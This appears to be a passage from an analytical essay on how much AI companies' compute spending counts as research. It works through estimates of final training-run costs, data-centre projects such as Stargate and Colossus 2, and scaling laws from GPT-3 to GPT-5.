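       × price per chip-hour
```

They matched each spending period with models released a quarter later, because companies pay to develop a model some months before it comes out.

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is one example. Epoch AI estimates that training it took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations. We assume that it took 2 × 10^25, and that OpenAI used Nvidia's H100 chips at 25% of their peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, at $2 per chip per hour.

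```
FLOP per chip-hour = 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600  ≈ 8.9 × 10^17
chip-hours         = 2 × 10^25 / (8.9 × 10^17)    ≈ 22.5 million
cost               = 22.5 million × $2            ≈ $45 million
```

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the utilisation or the price. For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation in ordinary training and $1.50–$3.00 per chip-hour. With those ranges, the same 2 × 10^25 operations could cost between $24 million and $112 million. If the number of operations also varies, the range widens to between $12 million and $281 million.

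To combine such uncertainties, Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random sets of values and looked at the spread of the results. In each draw they used one price and one level of utilisation for all the models, reasoning that these depend mostly on the market and the period. This was the cautious choice, because drawing separate values for each model would have let high and low errors partly cancel out, making the totals look more certain than they are.

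Their central estimates for final training runs are 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

The OpenAI figure depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the machine that trained it than about the number of operations, so it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price per chip. It put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, and the run at 90 to 165 days. The resulting cost ranges from about $130 million to about $1.2 billion. The middle of the range (the geometric mean) is about $390 million, or about four-fifths of the roughly $480 million (9.6% of $5 billion) estimated for all OpenAI's final runs. If the other models' costs stay the same, the lowest GPT-4.5 estimate would reduce final runs' share of the $5 billion to about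 4%, and the highest would raise it to about 26%, which is still a minority. Both extremes are unlikely, since each would require all three inputs to be wrong in the same direction.

The $5 billion is uncertain too. It comes from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. According to press reports, OpenAI put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research part spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years and doubled the research part to $2 billion. If it had guessed three, the total would be $6 billion and final runs would make up 8% of it. Without any adjustment, the total would be $4 billion and the share 12%. The $5 billion estimate is at least compatible with OpenAI's audited R&D expense for 2024, which was $7.81 billion and would leave $2.8 billion for staff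 and everything else.

Most of the uncertainty about MiniMax comes from Hailuo 02, a video generator. Denain and Wu estimate that training it cost $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. The top of that range is more than a third of MiniMax's R&D compute spending. If they leave the Hailuo family out of the final runs, those runs' share of R&D compute falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. They consider this a lower bound because they could not also remove the experiments behind Hailuo from the total. Whether a video generator counts as AGI research at all is a separate question, and it affects a product line that brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue.

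The two sources for MiniMax's total also conflict. Denain and Wu give $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending gives $142 million for the last nine of those months. Unless MiniMax spent nothing in the first three, the two figures can't be measuring the same thing. If the nine-month figure is right and spending was even, the full-year total is about $189 million and the final-run share drops from 22.6% to about 17%.

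Z.ai's disclosed spending includes only what it paid outside suppliers for computing. Z.ai also owns some machines, and counting their research use would raise the total and lower the 12.3% figure.

The assumed chip utilisation matters more for newer models than for the ones in the study. Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently because the model produces its attempts one word at a time. Denain and Wu put its utilisation at 5–20% in their main text but at 1–10% in their appendix. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning cost about $6 million at 10% utilisation and about $56 million at 1%. As developers move more of their training to this stage, cost estimates based on operation counts become less reliable.

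Denain and Wu warn that all these percentages are shares of money, not of operations. Suppose that OpenAI's final runs used the chips at 30% of their peak and everything else used them at 10%. Final runs would then account for 9.6% of the dollars but 24% of the operations. The dollar share shows what the research cost, but anyone who estimates AI progress from the amount of calculation needs the operations share and would be far off using the dollar share.

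Even with these uncertainties, it seems safe to say that final training runs accounted for well under half of R&D compute spending at the three companies. The exact percentages are not reliable enough to use in other calculations. For example, OpenAI's 9.6% applies to 2024, so multiplying it by the $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for R&D in 2025 would give a poorly supported estimate of about $1 billion.

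Denain and Wu also looked for signs of imitation. A company at the frontier has to try many ideas to find the few that work, while a follower can copy those and spend more of its budget on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, since it spends the highest share of the three companies on final runs. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with its model Claude to train on, which would be one way to save on experiments. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu admit that three companies are too few to establish whether the pattern holds. If it did, it would support treating experiment compute as the part of the budget that produces new knowledge.

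### Experiments that are not basic research

In 2024, nine-tenths of OpenAI's R&D compute went to work other than the final training runs of released models. This doesn't show that OpenAI used most of its R&D compute for fundamental research, which is usually risky and exploratory and can take many years to produce useful results. Most experiments on language models may not fit that description. A developer can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on R&D outside final training runs just to make next year's product slightly better.

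Epoch AI's description of the nine-tenths supports this objection. That share includes basic research, but also artificial training data, tests of how methods behave at larger scales, and "derisking runs", which engineers use to find problems before they commit to an expensive final run. Under the Frascati Manual's definitions, a derisking run for a planned product is experimental development. Epoch AI has no estimate of how the money is divided among these uses.

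"Unreleased models" is a particularly mixed category. Epoch AI counted final training runs only for models that OpenAI released or announced by the end of March 2025, so the nine-tenths includes any 2024 spending on models that came out later, even on their final training runs. It also includes spending on abandoned models. An abandoned model may have taught its developers more than a successful one, or it may simply have been a worse version of what they already had.

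The accounts can't settle this, because ASC 730 allows a single total for research and development, and a split by type would depend on what the researchers had in mind. Even a full breakdown of chip-hours would be a poor measure of basic research, because a new idea can need little computing at first. Researchers trained the models in the original transformer paper on one machine with eight chips, which would be a tiny part of a modern developer's computing bill. A company might have a tenth of its researchers on speculative projects and give them a hundredth of its chips. Staff time would be a better measure of basic research, although it is a bad way to divide the cost of a cluster, for the reasons in the previous section.

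The objection is also mistaken in equating basic research with research that is speculative and slow to pay off. The OECD calls research basic if it has no particular application in view. A ten-year AGI project to build a machine that learns as people do would be highly speculative, but the OECD would not call it basic because it has an application in view. A quick study of why a model makes a certain kind of mistake can be basic research without being speculative.

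The objection works well against anyone who cites R&D budgets as evidence of a boom in fundamental AI research. It is weaker against the claim that these companies are doing AGI research, because research towards AGI need not be fundamental in either sense. Derisking runs are direct AGI research if improving today's language models step by step is enough to reach AGI. But if AGI needs ideas that nobody has had yet, most of the $19.18 billion was spent on something other than AGI research. The dispute over what AI funding proves centres on this disagreement, which no accounting standard will resolve.

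## Data centres and power supply: Stargate and Colossus 2

Company accounts record computing already used, but many of the sums in headlines are for computing that does not exist yet. Many of those headlines are about two American projects, Stargate and Colossus 2. Stargate is a plan by OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank to build data centres across the United States. Colossus 2 is a single site in Memphis, Tennessee, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI began building in 2025. It now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI.

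### Who pays, who owns and who uses

Stargate began as a pledge of $500 billion for 10 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, according to RCR Wireless' *Oracle, OpenAI add 4.5 GW of Stargate AI capacity*. The founding partners put up about a tenth of the money. Introl, which sells data centre services, reports that SoftBank and OpenAI contributed $19 billion each, and Oracle and the investment firm MGX $7 billion each. Other investors and lenders provide the rest.

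Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven sites, with a planned total of more than 9 GW by 2029. Oracle will own the chips at five of them and SoftBank at two, but OpenAI will use them all. The most advanced site, in Abilene, Texas, needs enough electricity for the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure (Robb, 2025, *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*). Crusoe puts up the buildings, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI pays to use them. Because all four companies can truthfully announce the same capacity, adding up their announcements would count it four times.

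Ownership is simpler at Colossus 2, where SpaceX owns the chips, but the use is more mixed. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three users: SpaceX's own AI division, Anthropic and the coding tool Cursor. SpaceX wrote in its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026) that it was training its model Grok 5 at the site while selling capacity to outsiders. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity there and at the older Colossus 1.

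By late 2026 the two projects had got this far:

| | Stargate | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | $500bn for 10 GW | At least 13 GW across all SpaceX sites by the end of 2027, with no price |
| Signed | 4.5 GW from Oracle, reportedly within a deal worth $30bn a year | $1.25bn a month from Anthropic, for Colossus 1 and 2 together |
| Spent (estimate) | $31.2bn at Abilene | $35.8bn |
| In operation | At Abilene, 618 MW confirmed and 824 MW estimated | 946 MW (estimate) |

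Announced targets are easy to change. In August SpaceX expected to have up to 10 GW by the end of 2027, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026), and in October the company raised the target to at least 13 GW. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that meeting the new target would cost at least $225 billion in 2027 alone, about six times what Colossus 2 has cost so far.

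Contracts are firmer, but less firm than they look. The figure of $30 billion a year for Oracle comes from a press report, which Edwards (2025) repeats in *OpenAI and partners are building a massive AI data center in Texas*. Anthropic's payments would exceed $40 billion over the full term, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). But either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can only count on about $3.75 billion at any one time. That is probably why SpaceX, according to SiliconANGLE, reported only $14.1 billion of contracted sales from all the cloud agreements it signed that quarter. OpenAI has since signed for far more capacity, including one lease that on paper is as big as the whole original pledge. In August 2026 it leased a 10 GW campus from a SoftBank subsidiary, as Deutscher (2026) reported in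 *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*.

The spending figures come from Epoch AI's estimates of what each site contains, not from company accounts. SpaceX's results allow a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of Colossus 2 rose by $17.2 billion between early April and mid-June 2026. SpaceX's AI capital expenditure for that quarter was $15.8 billion, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026). The two figures are about as close as one could expect, since companies don't pay for equipment on the day they switch it on.

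The capacity in operation is also uncertain. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* assumes that the last two were running by 1 November, because an earlier building took about seven months to get from a similar stage to operation. Epoch AI has had to correct a similar inference before. On 17 April it reported 0.6 GW in operation at Abilene because four buildings looked finished. Five days later it halved the figure because a post by Oracle implied that only two were working, according to its *Changelog*.

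### What a gigawatt costs

A site's power can mean what the servers draw, what all the computing equipment draws (IT power), or what the whole site draws, including cooling (facility power). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Abilene has 0.82 GW of IT power and about 1.2 GW of facility power, so its $31.2 billion cost is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $26 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

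For one gigawatt of server power, the costs are roughly these:

| Part | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chips and other IT hardware | $30bn |
| Electrical equipment | $5.6–6.3bn |
| Building shell | $1.4–2.1bn |
| Cooling, land and everything else | $5.6–7bn |
| Electricity | $0.6–0.7bn a year |

Epoch AI's estimate includes $14 billion for everything except IT hardware. The breakdown of that sum uses percentages from Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips*, a stockbroker's newsletter, so it is less reliable than the total. The investment firm Bernstein reached a similar figure for power equipment. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports that Bernstein assigned about 6% of its total of a little over $30 billion to generators and turbines, 5% to transformers and 4% to the systems that bridge power cuts, which comes to about $5 billion.

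The electricity figure follows from Epoch AI's model of a site with 1 GW of IT power. The site uses another 14% for cooling and other overheads, runs at 71% of capacity on average and pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

```
energy = 1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 billion kWh
cost   = 7.1 billion kWh × $0.0834        ≈ $0.59 billion a year
```

Owning and running this site costs about $8.5 billion a year in the same model, so electricity is only 7% of the total. The lifespan of the IT equipment matters much more. The yearly cost is about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven. The model assumes power from the grid, but electricity probably costs more at sites that generate their own, as Colossus 2 does with gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi.

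### From a gigawatt to the chips that do research

Nvidia's GB200 chip draws about 1,833 watts in a typical server. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) adds 14% for networking and other IT equipment, for a total of about 2,090 watts. The percentage for cooling is also 14%, by coincidence.

```
chips per GW of IT power = 1,000,000,000 W / 2,090 W ≈ 480,000
```

Abilene gives almost the same answer, because Crusoe has said that each 103 MW building holds 50,000 chips, or 2,060 watts per chip.

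About half of OpenAI's compute went to R&D in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a smaller share than in 2024. At that share, 240,000 of the 480,000 chips would be used for R&D. If final training runs still took about a tenth of R&D compute, as they did in 2024, they would use 24,000 chips, leaving 216,000 for other R&D. Under the use-based view, 216,000 or 240,000 chips would count as research, depending on whether final runs are included, while under the input-only view none would.

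The one-half share for R&D is uncertain. It comes from reported compute spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, of which about $8 billion was for R&D. But OpenAI's audited accounts list $10.59 billion of R&D payments to Microsoft alone. If all of that was for computing, the R&D share was about 65%, or 310,000 chips per gigawatt. Both shares are also averages for the whole company. OpenAI has not published a breakdown for Abilene, which could do much more or much less training than its other sites.

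### Who uses the world's AI compute

OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share from the 1.9 GW of capacity that OpenAI had disclosed. It assumed that OpenAI's chips resembled the mix Nvidia was selling in each year, and converted them into equivalents of one chip, the H100. This gave 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave 1.64 million, which is close enough to support the first estimate.

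The world total is harder to estimate. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but some were still waiting to be installed. About 16 million were working if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI's 1.74 million is 11% of the larger number and 14.5% of the smaller, hence the range of 10 to 15%. That range leaves out the uncertainty about OpenAI's own chips, and combining the extremes of both estimates would widen it to between 8% and 18%.

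Epoch AI's central estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents, or 38% of 16 million. They would be 51% of 12 million, but that share is too high, because slower installation would also leave Google and Meta with fewer working chips. The figures for those two are the weakest part of the estimate. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business, but Epoch AI had to guess how much of each half went to Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's 90% interval for DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million. The five developers' share is therefore probably under half.

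If OpenAI used half of its compute for R&D, that R&D accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the world's AI compute. If the other four developers divided theirs in the same way, R&D at all five accounted for less than a quarter. Much of the rest runs other systems, such as those that choose advertisements and posts for social media users. Some of it presumably supports research at smaller developers, so AI research as a whole may use more than a quarter. Still, counting all the world's data centre spending as AGI research probably overstates spending on that research several times over.

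The global total could become a better guide if the largest developers' compute keeps growing faster than everyone else's. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples, which would give them about 80% within five years.

### When power is the scarcest input

Suppose a developer has 480,000 chips but only enough power for 400,000. The 80,000 idle chips, with their servers and networks, cost about $4.4 billion at the prices above. Generators to run them would cost well under half a billion dollars and give the developer 20% more usable compute. In Gan's model, with the exponent at one half and the research share unchanged, this would speed up capability research by almost 10%. Spending the same money on more chips would achieve nothing, because there would be no power to run them.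 If the aim is to speed up AGI research, there is a case for counting the generators as research spending.

Power seems to have been a constraint. TechInsights' *SpaceX's Quiet AI Empire Revealed in Galactic S-1* (2026) argued in May that the bottleneck was compute and power infrastructure, not chips as the industry had thought. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) reported that faults in power and cooling equipment took Abilene offline for days at a time in its first winter. But by August, Space Daily was describing chips and memory as the emerging physical limits on SpaceX's expansion, and Musk was warning that chip production wasn't growing fast enough.

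The argument is useful for deciding what to buy next, but it doesn't work for classifying spending, because an input to research doesn't become research when it is scarce. Otherwise, a gas turbine would be research while power was short and stop being research when memory ran short, although the turbine had not changed. Permits would count too. Thomas (2026) reported in Cleanview's newsletter that Texas approved a 2.6 GW gas plant for the Stargate site in Shackelford County in November 2026, soon after ending a two-month pause on such permits. The official who approved it may have done more for OpenAI's future experiments than many of its researchers did that week, but approving a power plant is not AI research.

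Electricity can still count as a research cost in proportion to its use, as it does in official statistics, but that proportion can mislead at a single site. Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, wrote that the company would use the Colossus capacity for inference, according to Business Insider, so by workload the electricity there serves customers. But Anthropic may have moved some customers to Memphis and freed chips elsewhere for experiments, in which case the Memphis turbines did speed up its research. Or new customers may have taken all of the extra capacity. An outsider can't tell which happened without knowing what Anthropic would have done without the deal. Company-wide figures avoid this problem because they would include any chips freed for research.

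### Are research clusters like particle accelerators?

Someone who holds the scale-as-research view could reply that their argument doesn't depend on necessity. Physicists design a particle accelerator around the experiments they want to do, some of which are impossible without it, and they don't treat it as just another supply, like paper or heating. A cluster built to reach an untried scale seems to be the same kind of instrument, and its power supply is part of it.

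Colossus 1 is perhaps the closest real case. xAI built it in 122 days as a training cluster. In September 2025 it was the largest fully operational cluster that worked as a single machine, with about 230,000 chips, according to *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025), which excluded Google's training across several sites. Less than two years after Colossus 1 opened, xAI's new parent, SpaceX, leased all of it to a competitor, Anthropic, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists as the only user since May 2026. SpaceX has found several commercial tenants for its chips, which would be much harder to do for a large particle accelerator. The leases helped to raise its AI revenue to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026).

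Builders learn from projects like these. Crusoe followed what Cleanview calls a "fail and iterate" strategy at Abilene, and some of that work might well qualify as R&D. But Crusoe learned how to build large data centres quickly, which is knowledge about construction and power engineering. That knowledge would be just as useful to a company that wanted the chips for recommending videos.

The accelerator comparison also gives less support to the scale-as-research view than it seems to. An accelerator used only for experiments has a research share of 100%, so the use-based view already counts all of its costs as research. An AI cluster would get the same treatment only if its owner reserved it for experiments throughout its life. One record-breaking run would not be enough, because even if a 90-day run occupied every chip and counted entirely as an experiment, it would take up only about 5%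 of the cluster's time over five years.

Records of which jobs the chips ran would be the best evidence for reclassifying a facility. If OpenAI showed that 90% of Abilene's chip-hours went to experiments, the site would count as mainly a research facility under the use-based view, even though Oracle owns the chips. A binding commitment not to sell capacity would be weaker evidence, because chips reserved for research can still stand idle. A lease to a company that serves customers, like the one at Colossus 1, is evidence against classifying a site as research, but either party can end that lease with 90 days' notice, so the classification should state the date it applies to. A site's size, its price and its owner's announcements don't help to classify it. The Shackelford County site already had a projected cost of $53 billion in July 2026, but no chips were running there, according to Epoch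 AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, so there was nothing to classify as research.

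## Is training a larger model research? From GPT-3 to GPT-5

The final training run of a new and larger model could be an experiment or the manufacture of a product, and even a full log of a data centre's jobs would not be enough to classify it. Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, but defenders of the view that scaling is research rest much of their case on them. OpenAI's GPT series is the obvious test. Each whole-numbered generation before GPT-5 used about 100 times the training compute of its predecessor, but GPT-5 did not, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

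### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs to predict the loss of a larger one. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as models, datasets and compute grow, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude.

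The best-known formula came two years later from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

```
L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β
```

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text isn't fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. A training run takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the available compute limits how far a developer can raise N and D.

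With these constants, the formula gives the following losses for GPT-3, for two models that Hoffmann and colleagues compared (Gopher and Chinchilla), and for an imaginary model with 100 times Chinchilla's compute:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175bn | 300bn | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280bn | 300bn | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
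| Chinchilla | 70bn | 1.4tn | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Imaginary | 700bn | 14tn | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

If the formula still holds at that size, the imaginary model's loss would be 1.81, only about 6% below Chinchilla's. Chinchilla's average uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to a choice among 6.9 equally likely options, and the imaginary model's would be equivalent to a choice among 6.1. The formula doesn't predict what a model with that loss could do. Such a model might write slightly better prose, or it might solve problems that no earlier model could.

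### GPT-3 and the mistake of 2020

GPT-3 is the best evidence that a large training run can reveal something new. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, its developers' 2020 paper, found that it could often pick up a task from a few examples in the user's request, without further training. Sutskever told Patel that after the scaling laws and GPT-3, everyone suddenly realised that they should scale.

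But the advice on how to scale was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should each grow by about 3.2 times. Their work led to a common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026), while GPT-3 had fewer than two. At the 20-to-1 ratio, GPT-3's compute would have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

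The error came from the design of the small experiments. Kaplan and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, with the same schedule for shrinking the updates to the weights. They then measured losses before the schedule had finished, which made training on less text look less effective than it is. Many of their test models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

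Training larger models did not reveal that developers were using too little text for each model's size. GPT-3, Jurassic, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG, among the largest language models of their time, had between 175 and 530 billion parameters, and their developers trained each on 270 to 300 billion tokens. A developer can usually afford to train a model of that size only once, so there was no smaller model trained with the same compute on more text to compare it with.

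Hoffmann and colleagues found the error mainly by training more than 400 small models. In one of their three methods, they set nine compute budgets and looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss within each. The largest of these budgets was less than a hundredth of what Gopher had used. They then tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

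Chinchilla is probably the clearest case of a big training run that was also an experiment, because its developers had a theory, a prediction and a fair comparison. Yet it used no more compute than Gopher. The run had to be large to convince anyone, but it didn't need the record amounts of compute that the scale-as-research view emphasises.

Later developers moved away from the 20-to-1 ratio for commercial reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that the ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects millions of users may train a small model on far more text than the ratio implies, because a small model is cheaper to run. The extra training compute is used to reduce operating costs, so it looks more like production than research.

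### GPT-4 and results known in advance

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the most basic result of GPT-4's training run, the model's final loss, shortly after the run began. Researchers fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Without looking at any partial results from GPT-4's run, they used the curve to predict its final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code, and the prediction was very accurate.

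This seems to count against calling the run research, because the Frascati Manual requires uncertainty at the outset and OpenAI had worked hard to remove it. Repeatedly adjusting a model of that size by trial and error would be too expensive. On this evidence, OpenAI did the research in the small runs and used the large one only to carry out the plan.

Abilities were harder to predict than loss. OpenAI forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the forecasts were good, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. It scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated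 bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th, and its mark in advanced calculus rose from 1 to 4 out of 5. But its score didn't improve on the writing section of the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. The loss curve doesn't show these differences between tasks.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, a 2024 paper on this gap, offers a partial explanation. A model's score on a multiple-choice question depends on the probabilities it gives to the right answer and to a few particular wrong ones. The probabilities of those wrong answers can fluctuate as the model grows, even while its average loss falls steadily. Predictions of the loss itself can also fail. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues on runs larger than those used to fit it, and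 the predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew. A developer who trains a model far larger than the ones behind the prediction therefore still learns something from the result.

An uncertain outcome doesn't by itself make an activity research. A film studio can't predict whether a film will succeed, but shooting it isn't research. OpenAI has a better claim because it recorded some predictions before training finished and then checked them. That was research, but it added little to the cost of a training run the company would have carried out anyway. Under the Frascati rule for first-of-its-kind power stations, the forecasts and tests would probably count as R&D, but most of the compute would not.

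OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and training method, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement over GPT-3.5 came from scale. This secrecy doesn't disqualify the work as R&D, but it meant the public learned much less from the training run than OpenAI did.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) called it a "research preview" and a step forward in scaling up both pre-training and post-training (the later stages, including reinforcement learning). *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* guesses that the model may have used ten times as much training compute as GPT-4o, based on OpenAI's remark that "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities".

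OpenAI's engineers learned from training GPT-4.5. Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of an OpenAI podcast, describes about two years of work, including derisking runs, towards a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. In the notes *GPT-4.5*, Glenn Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company couldn't have trained the model on precisely the same systems as GPT-4. Knowing how to run a training job of that size is closer to AI research than knowing how to build a data centre quickly, as Crusoe learned to do at Abilene, but it is still mostly knowledge about computer systems.

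GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which Lockwood puts at 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o. The disappointment with the model was about how useful it was for its price, whereas a scaling law predicts loss. A model can have exactly the loss its developers predicted and still be a poor product, so Lockwood goes too far in calling GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws".

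Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5. If so, the company planned a flagship product and released it as a research preview when it fell short. OpenAI may well have learned more from this than it would have from a success, but learning from a disappointing product doesn't make building it research. If it did, companies could reclassify any failed product as research afterwards.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and one of the two main reasons it gives is that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. Until around September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement learning techniques then produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques made it possible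 to get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though it warns that this figure is rough and depends on the benchmark. In its example, a developer can cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training, which brings the total down to about a ninth of what it would have been.

The other reason is that OpenAI couldn't yet apply the new techniques at GPT-4.5's scale. In reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task takes more computing power with a larger model. The tasks also have to be carefully designed, which takes time, and the training needs a lot of preliminary testing. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, so OpenAI had little time to spare. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

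Meanwhile, OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $8–9 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. It was probably running more experiments than ever, but measuring its research by the size of the latest flagship run would have suggested that it was cutting back. This is a problem for the view that scaling is research, at least as a way of measuring research. Nor does a small final run mean that the model was cheap, since the experiments that made the run possible were expensive.

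Training compute is hard to define. As Epoch AI notes, a developer could use a large model to write training data for a small one. It isn't clear whether the small model's training compute should then include the compute used to train the large one. If it should, some of the largest runs are inputs to later models as well as attempts to build a product.

Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. It would then soon make up most of a model's training compute, and further growth would require more compute in total. On this reasoning, GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but their release alone doesn't show whether this forecast was right.

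### Sutton and Sutskever on scale

People who want to spend more on compute often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers who want results soon tend to build their own knowledge of a problem into a program. This helps for a while, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and simpler methods that can use more of it eventually do better. Sutton recommends building in only methods that can find complex patterns for themselves, because the contents of minds are too complicated to write down by hand.

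Sutton's essay gives advice about which methods to look for and doesn't claim that buying more chips is research. In his account, more computation "inevitably becomes available" because chips get cheaper, without any work by AI researchers, so compute is an input, although the most important one. The GPT series also grew much faster than falling chip prices would explain. If the cost of computation halves every two years, the same budget buys 100 times as much after about 13 years. GPT-4 came less than three years after GPT-3, so most of any hundredfold increase between them must have come from higher spending.

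Sutskever distinguishes scaling from research more sharply. In the November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. In the second period, companies could rely on one recipe, pre-training with more data and compute. Sutskever argued that pre-training data was running out and that nobody should expect another hundredfold increase in scale to transform everything. He concluded that the field was back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

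Sutskever's main reason was that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but who will probably have a worse career than a student who does well after 100 hours. He thought companies made the problem worse by choosing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and thought a system able to learn like a human was 5 to 20 years away.

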